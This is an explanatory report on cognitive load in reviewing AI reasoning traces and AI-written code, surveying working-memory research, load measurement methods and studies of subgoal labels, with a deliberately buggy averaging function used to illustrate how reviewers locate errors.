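# Cognitive load in reviewing AI reasoning and code: whether splitting the output into named parts helps, and whether reviewers should write the names

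## What a reviewer must hold in mind

Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory, the small store in which a person holds and combines information. Educational psychologists developed the idea to explain why some lessons overwhelm students, and researchers have since applied it to people who read code. It applies equally to people who check AI output. A model that solves a problem step by step writes intermediate text before its answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, while a coding model produces a change to existing code. In both cases, a reviewer may have to decide whether the result is right, and a single bad step among many sound ones can make it wrong.

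Segmenting, which means dividing the text or code into visible parts, may make checking easier. The parts can be unnamed, or each can have a name that describes its purpose. Whether segmenting helps depends on what fills a reviewer's working memory.

### Checking code and checking reasoning

Developers usually submit code changes as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the changes join the main code. AI systems write a growing number of these requests. *Code Review Comprehension* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten experienced reviewers thought aloud through 25 reviews from their own queues. In 23 of these, the reviewer built up context, mostly from the title and description, before reading the code. Some reviewers started at what they called the core of the change and followed the flow of data and execution outward. Reviewers compared what they found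 with the solution they had expected and the one they would have thought ideal, then decided whether to approve, comment or ask for changes.

The purpose of a change seems to matter more to reviewers than anything else about it. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), a paper on the order in which people review files, cites earlier work in which engineers most needed the rationale for a change and got it mainly from its author's description.

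Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed that reviewers mostly read changes of up to about 176 lines from top to bottom, but looked for ways to break up the work when changes were larger. One reviewer, who had reviewed only part of a change, explained that "it is impossible to fit [it] into my head". These reviewers had a reputation for being good, so novices may work differently, and observing reviewers does not establish which habits catch more defects.

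Reviewing a reasoning trace involves much the same operations as reviewing code. Suppose a model has to average the positive readings among 4, −2 and 6. It writes that the positive readings are 4 and 6, their sum is 10, their count is 2, and the average is therefore 5. The reviewer understands the question, follows each step back to the steps it depends on (the division needs both the sum and the count), compares the answer with the question and decides whether to accept it. The intermediate values are written out, which saves the reviewer some calculation. But prose has no test suite, and a long trace may include attempts that the model later abandons, so the reviewer also has to keep track of which results still hold.

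### The limits of working memory

The best-known figure for the capacity of short-term memory is George Miller's "seven, plus or minus two", from 1956. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) argued that Miller had offered the number as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. From a wide range of experiments, Cowan estimated the real limit at three to five chunks, about four on average. A chunk is a group of items strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with anything else the person has in mind. Someone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the letters fbicbsibmirs has four chunks to remember instead of twelve separate letters.

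Reviewers can always look at the code again, so Cowan's limit does not mean that they can cope with only four lines. Cowan excluded tasks in which the material stays in view, because people can then refill their memory by looking back. Critics have also disputed the limit itself. Cowan answers seven opposing views, including the view that items fade with time and that no fixed number of places exists.

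People under load may still remember items but lose track of temporary links, which Oberauer (2019) calls bindings. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer had people memorize word lists of different lengths and then tested them on a randomly chosen word. Longer lists produced more errors, but people mostly confused the correct word with another from the same list and very rarely chose a word from outside it. The extra length impaired their memory for bindings but not for the words themselves.

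Code consists largely of such links, since every variable ties a name to a value. In *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021) showed 15 people ten pairs such as x = 4, for two seconds each, and then asked for the values. People recalled 6.5 on average when the names were single letters and 7.2 when they were nouns. Both averages are well above four, but nothing distracted people before they recalled the pairs. In another experiment, participants worked through a small program one line at a time and could not look back. They handled about 5.9 variables before making a mistake, a drop too small to be statistically reliable. Of their 101 errors, 53 were consistent with mixing up two variables. Arithmetic errors tended to come early, at a median of line 3.5, and mix-ups later, around line 7, when there were more variables to confuse.

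Those conditions are harsher than a reviewer's, so Crichton and colleagues also ran a version in which the whole program remained available, with each line blurred until the participant pointed at it. Participants then reread lines they had forgotten. People who started from the last line and looked up values as they needed them made 1.37 more return visits per line than people who read from the top. For a reviewer with the full text on screen, a memory limit may slow the review before it reduces accuracy.

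### Which load a better presentation can remove

John Sweller gave the first full account of cognitive load theory in 1988. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) distinguishes intrinsic load from extraneous load. Intrinsic load depends on the material and on what the reader already knows, so it changes only when one of those does. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented, and a better layout can remove it.

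Both depend on element interactivity, the number of items that a person must consider together for the material to make sense. This is different from the amount of material. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) gives the example of the periodic table, which has many symbols to learn, but a student can learn them one at a time. Solving a/b = c for a is short but much more demanding. The paper counts every symbol and operation that a novice has to relate, such as multiplying the left side by b, doing the same on the right to keep the sides equal, and canceling b against b. The total is 28 elements for a novice, whereas an expert who knows the whole procedure retrieves it as one.

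They count extraneous load the same way. When the text of a geometry solution is separate from the diagram, a student has to search for each angle the text mentions, which they estimate involves about eight elements. Writing the steps into the diagram reduces that to perhaps two, though the geometry is the same.

Such counts are estimates, because nobody can measure precisely what a reader knows. Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into small differences. Rating scales and sensors are other ways to measure load.

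The theory once had a third category, germane load, which was the effort that goes into learning. In 1998 Sweller and colleagues counted it toward the total load and proposed that it took up whatever working memory a cut in extraneous load had freed. The total should therefore have stayed the same after such a cut, but many experiments found that it fell. Sweller and colleagues now use "germane" for the working memory that a person devotes to the intrinsic part of a task, and no longer count it as a separate load.

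Applying these ideas about students to reviewers takes some care. Searching for where a variable got its value is plainly extraneous load for a reviewer. Working out what a passage is for is harder to classify. A student may lose nothing when a teacher supplies the purpose, but a reviewer has to judge whether the passage achieves it. Some of the effort that a ready-made name saves may have been part of that check.

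### Chunks and segments

A chunk is a unit in the reader's memory, whereas a segment is a part of the text on the page. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues use "chunking" for what this report calls segmenting, in which reviewers divide a pull request by commit, file or functional area. Segmenting gave the reviewers less to consider at a time but could make them lose their overview of the change. In two of the reviews, the reviewer finished by rereading the entire change from top to bottom to check that it was consistent.

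The same segment of code can match a chunk in an experienced programmer's memory but not in a beginner's. Margulieux, Morrison and Decker (2020) show this with an if-statement in *Reducing withdrawal and failure rates in introductory programming*. An experienced programmer evaluates the statement in a single step. Beginners first work out which statements belong together, then determine whether the condition is true, and then follow the right branch.

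Cowan repeats McLean and Gregg's older description of three ways chunks form. The person may already know the unit, outside punctuation may suggest a grouping, or the person may impose one through attention and rehearsal. Blank lines and headings are outside punctuation, whereas a reader who divides and names the material is imposing a grouping. In every case, a segment saves memory only once the reader can remember it as one unit, which means knowing its result without rereading it.

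### A nine-line function

We can count the difference in a small function that must return the average of the positive readings in a list, or None when no reading is positive.

```python
def average_positive(readings):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for r in readings:
        if r > 0:
            total = total + r
            count = count + 1
    average = total / count
    return average
```

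The function works for most lists. But if no reading is positive, count is still zero on line 8, and the program stops with a division error instead of returning None. The author left out a guard, a test that handles the zero count before the division.

Here is the same code in three parts, each with a subgoal label, a short phrase that states what a group of steps or lines is for:

```python
def average_positive(readings):
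    # start both tallies at zero
    total = 0
    count = 0

    # add up and count the positive readings
    for r in readings:
        if r > 0:
            total = total + r
            count = count + 1

    # compute the average
    average = total / count
    return average
```

A reader who has never seen this pattern may still understand each line of Python as one item. In the plain version, this reader must relate nine lines to one another and to the two clauses of the requirement, which makes eleven items.

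With the labels, the same reader can work in stages. For the middle part, the reader must hold six items in mind: the four lines of the loop, the fact that both tallies start at zero, and the clause about positive readings. The last part also requires six: its own two lines, two results from the loop (total is the sum of the positive readings and count is their number), and both clauses of the requirement.

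| Reader | Plain version | Labeled version, at its busiest point |
|---|---|---|
| Knows Python, can carry each part forward as a unit | 11 | 6 |
| Knows Python, cannot yet treat the parts as units | 11 | 14 |
| Recognizes the whole pattern | 3 | 3 |

A reader who cannot treat the parts as units must still relate all eleven items and also read three labels. An expert sees one familiar pattern and two clauses, with or without labels. The fall from eleven to six also somewhat overstates the labels' benefit, since a reader of the plain version may find the same three groups without help, in which case the labels save only the work of finding them. All these numbers are rough in the way Chen and colleagues describe.

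None of this reveals the error. To see it, a reviewer has to combine five facts spread across all three parts and the requirement: count starts at zero, it grows only when a reading passes the test, a list may contain no such reading, the last part divides by count, and the required result when no reading passes is None. "Compute the average" describes the last two lines accurately, but it would be just as accurate if the guard were there, so a reviewer cannot tell from the label that the guard is missing. The smaller load may leave room to ask whether count can be zero, but the label does not prompt the question. An expert may ask it anyway, drawing on what Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues call efficiency knowledge, a store of common faults that reviewers can look for directly.

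Localization means identifying the step or line that contains the error, which here is the unguarded division. Noticing that the function can fail is not enough. Objecting that the loop skips readings of zero is a false alarm, because zero is not positive and the code is right to skip it.

It remains unclear whether reviewers check better when someone else supplies the parts and their names, and whether they check better when they write the names themselves. A reviewer who has to name the last part might write "average the positive readings, if there are any" and notice that the code has no such condition. Another might write "compute the average" and gain nothing from the effort. The answers may also depend on whether researchers measure how hard the work feels, how hard it measurably is, how well the reviewer understands the material, or how many errors the reviewer finds. A reviewer could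 find the labeled function easier to read, explain it correctly to a colleague, and still approve the division by zero.

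## How cognitive load is measured

Researchers can measure cognitive load by asking reviewers how hard the work felt, for example whether a labeled function was easier to read. These reports are the easiest evidence to collect, and many studies rely on them alone. Researchers can also time people's reactions while they work, or record their eye movements and brain activity. These methods do not always give consistent results, and none of them measures how many errors a reviewer finds.

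### Rating scales

The simplest instrument is a single question that the educational psychologist Fred Paas published in 1992. After a task, people rate their mental effort from 1 ("very, very low mental effort") to 9 ("very, very high mental effort"). *Development of an instrument for measuring different types of cognitive load* (Leppink, Paas and colleagues, 2013) cites reviews that judged scales of this kind reliable and valid for estimating overall load. It also notes that the number of answer options varies from study to study, and that many researchers ask how difficult the task was instead of how much effort it took. The two questions can get different answers, because a reviewer who gives up on a baffling trace may call it very difficult but report little effort.

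A single score cannot show what the effort went into. A reviewer might give a rating of 7 after hunting for the line that sets a variable, or after thinking hard about whether that variable can be zero. Felt effort is also a poor guide to results. The meta-analysis *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* (2024) found that learners who felt more effort judged that they had learned less, but felt effort was only indirectly related to what they actually learned.

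The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, has six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's view of how well the task went. Researchers often average them, so a tool that raised mental demand and lowered frustration could leave the score unchanged. People usually fill in both instruments after the task, so the scores also depend on what they noticed and remember.

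### A questionnaire with a score for each load

Leppink and colleagues developed a questionnaire in statistics lectures to measure intrinsic, extraneous and germane load separately. Students rate ten statements about a lesson from 0 ("not at all the case") to 10 ("completely the case"). In *Measuring cognitive load in introductory CS*, Morrison, Dorn and Guzdial (2014) adapted the questionnaire for programming, for example by changing a statement about complex formulas to one about complex program code.

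Three statements in the programming version target intrinsic load, such as "The activity covered program code that I perceived as very complex." Three target extraneous load, such as "The instructions and/or explanations during the activity were very unclear." The remaining four target germane load, such as "The activity really enhanced my understanding of the program code covered." Students who rate that last statement are judging how much they learned more than how much load they experienced. *Measuring the Cognitive Load of Learning to Program* (Zavgorodniaia, Duran and colleagues, 2020) reports that some of the questionnaire's developers later called the germane load score "self-perceived learning".

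Zavgorodniaia and colleagues tried the programming version on 175 people with little or no programming experience, who had just watched a 24-minute video about reading Python. The answers fell into three groups that matched the three types of load it was meant to measure. But ratings of the extraneous statements averaged about 1.7 on a scale that started at 1, so a clearer video could hardly have lowered them. Load scores did not differ significantly between versions of the video with text, audio or both. Each rating also covered the whole video, so it could not show changes in the load on working memory, which can happen within seconds.

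Measuring reviewers' cognitive load poses a further problem, because a pull request, unlike a lesson, may contain no instructions or explanations to rate. Researchers would have to write and test new statements, perhaps "I had trouble finding where values came from". Zavgorodniaia and colleagues warn that even subtle changes in wording may affect how people interpret such statements.

### Measures taken during the work

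In the second-task method, people do their main task and also respond to a simple signal, such as a vibration. The more working memory the main task takes up, the less is left for the signal, and the more slowly they respond. Researchers who study distracted drivers often use a standardized version called the detection response task. It measures the average reaction time and the share of signals the person missed.

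Reaction times to a signal follow changes in load as they happen and do not depend on how well people can judge their own mental effort. But they reflect only the total load, so a reviewer may respond slowly because the layout is confusing or because they are thinking hard about a suspicious step. The signal itself is also slightly distracting.

Eye trackers record where people look and for how long, and often the size of their pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort. A long look can mean confusion or care. Repeated looks back and forth between a variable's use and its definition are more informative, because they suggest that the reviewer is searching. Crichton and colleagues counted similar return visits. Brain imaging and electrodes on the scalp can track activity while someone reads code, but the equipment is usually expensive, hard to calibrate and sensitive to noise. Most of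 these physical signals cannot separate intrinsic from extraneous load either.

Time on task is easy to record but hard to interpret. In the averaging function, a reviewer who checks whether count can be zero has to trace it back through the loop, which takes longer than approving the code at a glance. If labels shorten the review by a minute, they might have made the search shorter or given reviewers enough confidence to skip the check, and we can't tell which from the time alone.

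### AI help with short Java programs

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, compared felt load, measured load and comprehension in the same people. Twenty novice computer science students each read six Java snippets: two of about 30 lines, two of about 45 and two of about 70. They read one snippet of each length without help, and for the other they could ask Google's chatbot Gemini anything on a second screen. Every student therefore worked in all six combinations of length and assistance (a 3×2 within-subjects design). The researchers varied which snippet came with AI.

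After the reading period, students lost access to Gemini and answered four multiple-choice questions with the code still in view. The questions covered the code's purpose, its structure, what it would do when run and how to modify it. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds during the reading and the quiz, and students pressed a button on their thumb in response. After the quiz they filled in the NASA-TLX and the Single Ease Question, a one-item rating of difficulty.

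| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reaction time overall | 11.2% slower with AI |
| Reaction time while reading | 12.7% slower with AI |
| Reaction time during the quiz | 6.9% slower after using AI |
| NASA-TLX | No significant difference (p = 0.18) |
| Single Ease Question | No significant difference (p = 0.16) |
| Average quiz score, out of 4 | 3.22 with AI, 3.23 without |
| Perfect quiz scores | 50.0% with AI, 58.3% without |

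The students' measured load rose, but their ratings did not show the increase. The paper's title claims more than this, because the students did not rate the AI-assisted tasks as significantly easier. They gave their ratings after a quiz taken unaided in both conditions, so some may have been rating the quiz as much as the reading. With 20 students, the study could have missed a modest difference in felt load.

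Typing does not explain the slower reactions. White and colleagues discarded responses made while students were typing, and the slowdown continued into the quiz, when nobody typed. The slowdown was similar for the short and long snippets (8.9% and 9.5%) and larger for the medium-length ones (15.2%), where students without AI had reacted unusually fast. Java experience made no detectable difference. The statistical model accounted for some students being generally faster or slower, but not for AI affecting some students more than others, which can make an average effect look more certain than it is.

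White and colleagues think that students with AI were doing two tasks at once, reading the code and managing the assistant. Some students did describe checking Gemini's explanation against their own. The researchers think the slower reactions during the quiz suggest that AI had replaced the effort needed to build a stable understanding. The quiz scores can't be used to test this, because so many were near the maximum. About a quarter of the students relied on the explanations instead of reading the code directly, and one complained of missing vital information while reading the AI's long answers. White and colleagues acknowledge that higher load can also be a sign of deeper engagement.

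The result suggests that adding explanations to code may increase reviewers' cognitive load, since they have to read and check the explanations too. But a short label inside the code may add much less load, because it requires no prompting or second screen.

### Load in developers' ordinary work

The students had set tasks and a time limit. For *Beyond Productivity* (2026), Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues instead followed 21 professional developers at the software company SAP through four days of normal work. The developers used a paper form to record each task, its start and end times, whether they used generative AI, and their cognitive load on a scale of 1 to 7. They also wore a wristband that recorded pulse, skin conductance and skin temperature.

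Ratings were about one point higher for tasks with AI, after the researchers adjusted for task type and length. Task type explained more of the variation than AI use did. Development work scored about 0.6 points above collaborative work and 1.4 above other activities, and ratings rose by about 0.4 with each additional hour. Of the wristband's eleven physical measures, only variation in skin temperature improved the prediction of ratings, explaining an additional 1.4% of their variation. Heart rate and skin conductance, which respond to mental load in laboratory tests, did not detectably improve the prediction.

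The higher ratings do not show that AI raised the load, because AI use was not randomly assigned. Developers may have turned to AI when a task was already hard, and sorting tasks into three broad categories does not rule that out.

The same developers rated individual AI-assisted tasks as more demanding, but when asked for a general opinion, they tended to agree that working with AI took less mental effort. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that recent or memorable events can dominate an overall impression. How researchers ask about labels could therefore affect the answer, since reviewers might say in a survey that labels make their work easier but rate individual labelled reviews as more demanding.

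### Whether people can tell the loads apart

The main criticism of separate scores is that people may not know how much of their difficulty comes from the material and how much from its presentation. Zavgorodniaia and colleagues point out that learners would generally need to understand instructional design to judge this. Similarly, a reviewer stuck in a long function may not know whether the algorithm is difficult or the code is badly written.

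Scores for intrinsic and extraneous load tend to rise together. Leppink and colleagues found correlations of 0.25, 0.41 and 0.61 in three statistics lectures, and Zavgorodniaia and colleagues found 0.41 for the Python video. Defenders of the questionnaire reply that two different things can be correlated, and that people's answers to the intrinsic and extraneous statements repeatedly form separate groups. The grouping is fairly weak evidence because it shows only that people distinguish between "complex" and "unclear", which they could do without correctly identifying the source of their difficulty.

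An experiment can test the scores more directly by changing one load and seeing which score changes. Leppink and colleagues had 58 students study a probability problem both in words and in unfamiliar formula notation. As the theory predicts, students with more prior knowledge reported lower intrinsic load, and those who saw the formula before the words gave the formula higher extraneous ratings. But the order also affected intrinsic ratings, which were lower for the version in words when it came second. Leppink and colleagues found this hard to explain. The students may have already learned something from the formula, or the words may have seemed simple by comparison. In *Effects of pairs of problems and examples on task performance* (2014), Leppink, Paas and colleagues later concluded that a slightly modified questionnaire could help researchers separate the two loads.

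Some researchers have taught participants cognitive load theory before asking them for ratings. Zavgorodniaia and colleagues suspect that some kinds of extraneous load are much easier to recognize than others. For instance, reviewers would probably notice that they kept scrolling to find a definition, but might not realize that the logic would have been easier to follow in a better order.

### What a study of labels would have to measure

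A well-designed experiment can separate intrinsic from extraneous load without relying on reviewers to tell them apart. Researchers could randomly assign reviewers of similar experience to see the same code or reasoning trace, with the same errors, either with or without labels. Intrinsic load would then be about equal in the two groups, so if total load were lower with labels, the labels probably reduced extraneous load. The researchers should measure total load with both a side signal during the review and an effort rating right afterward, since the two can disagree. A third group, with the same divisions but no names, would separate the effect of the names from the effect of segmenting.

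Total load could also fall because reviewers with labels check less, so the study has to test what they understand and count the errors they locate and the false alarms they raise. The material must be hard enough to keep most scores below the maximum, and the labels must not reveal the errors.

Lower load would support the claim only if reviewers still understood the output and found errors at least as well. Eye tracking could strengthen the evidence. If labels removed only needless search, reviewers of the averaging function should look back less often to check what count means but examine the division just as closely.

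## What ready-made subgoal labels do for learners and for experienced readers

Most of what researchers know about ready-made subgoal labels comes from studies of teaching. Since the 1990s, they have added labels to worked examples, which are problems with the whole solution written out, and found that students often solve new problems better afterward. Whether the labels reduce cognitive load is much less certain, because few of the programming studies measured it, and nearly all the participants were beginners.

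### How a label becomes a goal

Students often memorize the steps of an example without learning what the steps are for, so they get stuck on a problem that has the same structure but needs different steps. The psychologist Richard Catrambone studied this failure through the 1990s and proposed a subgoal learning model of how a label could prevent it. In the model, the label prompts the learner to group several steps, and the learner then tries to explain why they belong together. That explanation becomes a goal the learner can pursue in a new problem, even if the steps differ.

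Suppose a beginner studying the averaging function sees the label "add up and count the positive readings" above the loop. The beginner may wonder why one loop does both jobs, and work out that an average needs a sum and a count of the same items. When this learner is later asked for the average length of the capitalized words in a sentence, they know that the new program also needs a sum and a count, and only have to figure out how to get them. Someone who memorized the lines has to search the whole program for what to change.

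Catrambone (1994), in *Improving examples to improve transfer to novel problems*, tested the idea with probability problems. In one example, scientists take turns, in alphabetical order, choosing at random from eleven computers. The student must find the chance that the first three scientists get the computers with the lowest, second-lowest and third-lowest serial numbers, respectively. One group of students saw a formula with the numbers inserted. The other group also saw the formula, followed by each scientist's chance on a separate line with a description (1/11 for the first, 1/10 for the second and 1/9 for the third), which multiply to 1/990.

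The test problems changed parts of this procedure. In one, a manager unpacks 14 chairs and picks one of 11 secretaries at random to receive each chair. The chance that the first two secretaries alphabetically get the first two chairs is 1/11 × 1/10, but students often started from 14, the number of chairs, because the examples had started from the number of objects. In another, 14 children choose among 17 coat hooks, and students must find the chance that the seven tallest take the seven hooks nearest the door, in any order. The answer is 7/17 × 6/16 × 5/15, and so on down to 1/11, so the numerators change as well.

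In the first of three experiments, students who had seen the separate lines did better with the changing top numbers. They also did 11 percentage points better on the problem with the chairs, but that difference was not statistically reliable. The two groups also saw different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. A student who ignored the descriptions could still have learned to multiply separate chances.

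Catrambone considered a set of subgoals good if students who learned it went on to solve new problems, and he did not think that a problem has only one correct set. By the same reasoning, labels for reviewers would be good if they helped reviewers find more errors, regardless of how neatly the labels described the code.

### The name and the boundary

In later experiments, Catrambone kept the solution steps the same and varied the label. Some students saw a label that described what a group of steps was for, some saw the Greek letter Ω, which had no meaning in the problem, and others saw no label. In the averaging function, the equivalent of the Ω label would be a comment above the loop that was just "Ω".

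In an early experiment, less meaningful labels worked as well as meaningful ones. Catrambone concluded that a label helps mainly by showing learners which steps to group, after which they may work out the group's purpose themselves. In a follow-up experiment that took students' mathematical background into account, those with a stronger background did equally well with either kind of label, and better than similar students without labels.

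According to Margulieux, Catrambone and Guzdial (2016) in *Employing Subgoals in Computer Programming Education*, Catrambone (1998) found that labels stating a purpose worked better for novices than for advanced learners. He found the reverse for abstract labels, which left learners to supply the explanation.

Writing Ω beside a calculation marks off a group of steps, as a blank line would, but it also suggests that the steps produce one thing worth naming. Still, these results suggest that people with enough background can get much of the benefit from seeing the groups. An experienced reviewer might therefore gain as much from well-placed breaks as from names, though Catrambone's stronger students were still students learning from solutions they could trust.

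Research on multimedia lessons better shows the effect of dividing material without naming the parts. *A Meta-analysis of the Segmenting Effect* (Rey and colleagues, 2019) combined 56 investigations that compared lessons shown in parts with the same lessons shown continuously. Segmenting improved memory for the material by 0.32 standard deviations and performance on new problems by 0.36. It also lowered overall cognitive load by 0.23, but learners took considerably longer.

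Some of this benefit probably comes from the pauses. A narrated animation keeps moving while the viewer is still thinking about the last sentence, so a break gives them time to catch up. Reviewers can already stop wherever they like, so dividing a page of code would help them only by showing which lines belong together.

Subgoal labels are one kind of signaling, which means using visual or verbal cues, such as headings, arrows or colors, to show a lesson's structure. *A meta-analysis of how signaling affects learning with media* (Schneider, Beege and colleagues, 2018) found average gains of 0.53 standard deviations in memory and 0.33 in performance on new problems. Many of the cues only directed attention to the right place, so we can't infer much from these averages about the value of stating a step's purpose.

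### Labels in programming lessons

Good subgoal labels take a lot of work to write. Margulieux, Morrison and Decker describe how they wrote labels for a beginners' Java course in *Design and Pilot Testing of Subgoal Labeled Worked Examples* (2019). Morrison, who had taught programming for 23 years, solved problems while Margulieux, who had never learned to program, took notes and asked why she took each step. Experts often struggle to answer such questions because practice has made the steps feel like common sense or intuition. When a step was hard to explain, that usually showed where a subgoal belonged. The notes were complete once Margulieux could reliably solve new problems from them without help.

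Their labels for writing a loop include "define and initialize variables" and "determine termination condition". These would fit almost any loop, whereas "add up and count the positive readings" fits only a few. General labels suit students, who will have to write other loops, but a reviewer learns much less from them because they leave out what the loop under review is supposed to achieve.

Teachers may not go through this process for every lesson. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Subgoal Labels* (2026), a short guide, suggests using generative AI to supply the labels. That saves hours of interviewing but skips the test of whether a beginner can solve problems using the labels.

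Margulieux, Guzdial and Catrambone brought subgoal labels to programming in 2012. They used App Inventor, a language for making phone apps by dragging blocks of code together instead of typing. The 2016 paper by Margulieux and colleagues reports three App Inventor experiments. In the first, 40 students who had taken at most one programming course watched a short video of someone making an app, then made it themselves by following about 50 to 65 written steps. All the students got instructions divided into sections of no more than 18 steps. Half of them, chosen at random, also saw and heard labels such as "define variable". Because the unlabeled instructions were also partly segmented, the comparison mainly tests the effect of the names and the finer grouping.

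Students then had to change or extend the apps without the instructions. The easier tasks repeated familiar steps with a new part, such as playing a clap instead of a drum when someone tilted the phone. The harder tasks needed unfamiliar blocks but had the same subgoals. Students who had seen labels got 28.1 of the 46 solution parts right, compared with 20.6 for the others, and did better on both kinds of task. They also finished about five minutes sooner. A week after the first lesson, with no further teaching, the students who had seen labels got 6.0 of 11 parts right, compared with 4.1 for the others.

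The biggest difference the researchers singled out was in an easily forgotten part of one task. Students had to define a variable containing a list so that they could use the list elsewhere in the program. All of them had done this while following the instructions. On the test, about six in ten of the labeled group remembered to do it, but only about one in ten of the others did. Margulieux and colleagues suggest that the labeled group may have understood why the variable was needed, or that the label "define variable" may simply have reminded them of it more often.

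The second experiment repeated the first with 12 students who described their thinking as they worked on the tasks. Those who had learned with labels made 187 comments, and the others made 76. More of their comments were about planning the next part or checking whether a solution was right, and only they drew general conclusions about how App Inventor works. They also tried fewer blocks, 18.8 on average compared with 49.9, so they seem to have done less trial and error. Checking their own solutions is the closest these students came to reviewing. Each group had only six people, so one or two talkative students could account for much of the difference in comments.

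For the third experiment, the researchers recruited school computer science teachers, who took the lessons online. Of the 27 who started, 18 completed the two sessions analyzed. Teachers with labels got 26.6 of 32 parts right, and those without got 14.7. That is about twice the effect in the first experiment, but the researchers could not check whether the teachers looked back at the instructions during the tests. The advantage was much larger after the first lesson (9.7 to 3.0, out of 11) than after the second (8.0 to 4.7, out of 10).

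A larger experiment found almost no benefit from subgoal labels. In *Interaction of instructional material order and subgoal labels on learning in programming* (Schaeffer, 2015), 138 undergraduates, nearly twice as many as in the other three experiments combined, watched two instructional videos about App Inventor. The videos presented a worked example and general instructions in either order, with or without subgoal labels. Neither the order nor the labels affected how well students solved new problems, how they explained their solutions, how long they took, or their cognitive load. But students were better at outlining the procedure for making an app when they saw the worked example first, followed by instructions with labels.

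Schaeffer notes that the earlier successful studies used written instructions. This could matter because a reader can glance back at a label while working through the steps beneath it, but a viewer would have to rewind the video. Code under review is also text, so in this respect a review is more like the earlier experiments than Schaeffer's. But Schaeffer did not test written instructions, and the labels may be less effective than the small experiments suggested.

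### Labels throughout a course

These experiments lasted a few hours at most. Margulieux and colleagues used labels over a semester of introductory Java at an American university in 2018. Two sections, with 120 students, studied labeled worked examples whenever the class reached a new kind of problem, in five of the 15 weeks. Three other sections, with 145 students, studied ordinary examples. All five had the same quizzes and exams.

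| Measure | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 48% | 41% |
| Average exam score | 75% | 72% |
| Took only one or two of the four exams | 10% | 20% |
| Took all the exams but averaged 70% or less | 25% | 44% |

The labeled sections did reliably better on the quizzes, which came within a week of each new topic. The difference in average exam scores could have been due to chance. Margulieux and colleagues treat the last two rows as evidence that students with labels were about half as likely to withdraw or fail. Both figures are approximated from exams, since final grades also depended on other work. Labels seemed to help students who were likely to struggle the most. Those who had expected the course to be difficult averaged 74% on exams with labels and 67% without.

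The quizzes also asked students to explain in ordinary English how they would solve a problem, which tests understanding more directly than writing a program does. The researchers scored the answers without knowing which section a student was in. On the first quiz, 68% of students in the labeled sections gave an answer that connected the parts of the solution, compared with 37% of the others, and on the fourth, 66% did, compared with 34%. On a question about loops inside other loops, the labeled sections did slightly worse, at 12% compared with 19%, but the researchers had trouble agreeing on how to score it.

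The main weakness is that students chose their own sections, and Morrison, one of the researchers, taught both sections that used labels. The groups had similar backgrounds, but the study cannot separate the effect of the labels from the effect of her teaching. She may have been a better instructor or more enthusiastic about the new material.

A study in American high schools involved many more teachers. In *Effect of Implementing Subgoals in Code.org's Intro to Programming Unit*, Margulieux, Morrison and colleagues added subgoal labels to six lessons from Code.org, a nonprofit that supplies computing courses to schools. Students wrote programs that made a turtle draw shapes on the screen, and they could drag comments such as "Define function" or "Move turtle" into their code. The first two lessons provided some of these comments as an outline in the program. The next two only explained which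 subgoals the task needed, and in the last two, students chose whether to use the comments.

Students in the labeled lessons did better on problem-solving questions, but not on questions that tested knowledge, and they wrote longer answers to open questions. At least a third kept using the comments after the lessons stopped mentioning them. Their teachers thought struggling students found the subgoals most useful. However, these teachers had volunteered after an email explained the idea, and the comparison group was everyone else who used the course, so the two groups of teachers and students may have differed in other ways.

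### Higher scores without a measured fall in load

The usual explanation for these gains is that labels reduce extraneous load. A worked example needs a subject, such as the ages of survey respondents, and beginners often pay attention to the survey instead of the loop that processes the ages. A label directs them to the structure, which should leave more working memory for learning it.

Hardly anyone has tested this explanation in programming lessons. Of the six studies of ready-made labels above (counting the App Inventor experiments separately), only Schaeffer's reports a result for cognitive load, and labels made no difference to it. In the online experiment, teachers reported how difficult each app and task had been, and labels again made no reliable difference. In the other four studies, the researchers recorded scores, comments, time or behavior, and inferred the effect on load from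 those. For example, Margulieux and colleagues suggest that students with labels talked more in the think-aloud experiment because they had more working memory free, but the students could also have talked more because they had more to say.

Labels may still reduce load modestly despite the two results of no difference, because a sample of 18 teachers could easily be too small to detect a modest drop, particularly on a simple difficulty rating. But Catrambone's model gives a reason to expect little change in total load. If a label works by making learners ask why the steps belong together, it saves them some searching but adds that question to think about. They could learn more from the same effort.

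The teachers who saw labels scored far higher without finding the work harder. A similar result with reviewers would also be good, and it would support the claim that labels make effort more productive, but not the claim that they remove needless effort. The best evidence for the second claim is still the small average reduction in load from segmenting multimedia lessons.

### What experienced readers already see

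Labels may become less useful as readers gain experience. Help that benefits novices can be useless or harmful to people who already know the material, an effect called expertise reversal. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues demonstrated it in 1998 with trade apprentices learning to read electrical wiring diagrams. Beginners learned best from diagrams with written explanations inside them. After more training, the apprentices learned better from the diagrams alone. They no longer needed the text but found it hard to ignore, and reading it meant matching it against what they already knew.

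In 2001, the same researchers found a related pattern among apprentices learning to program industrial controllers. Worked examples helped beginners more than practice problems did, but the advantage disappeared as the apprentices gained experience. *A cornerstone of adaptivity* (Tetzlaff and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of expertise reversal, found that learners with little prior knowledge learned about half a standard deviation more when given more help during instruction, while those with more prior knowledge did about 0.4 standard deviations better with less help.

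These averages cover many kinds of help, and a five-word label is much easier to skip than a paragraph of explanation. The pattern also has exceptions. In the meta-analysis by Rey and colleagues, people with more prior knowledge gained more from segmenting than novices did, at least in how much they remembered. Dividing the material may still help readers who no longer benefit from having it explained, which would fit Catrambone's finding that stronger students did equally well when the label was a meaningless symbol.

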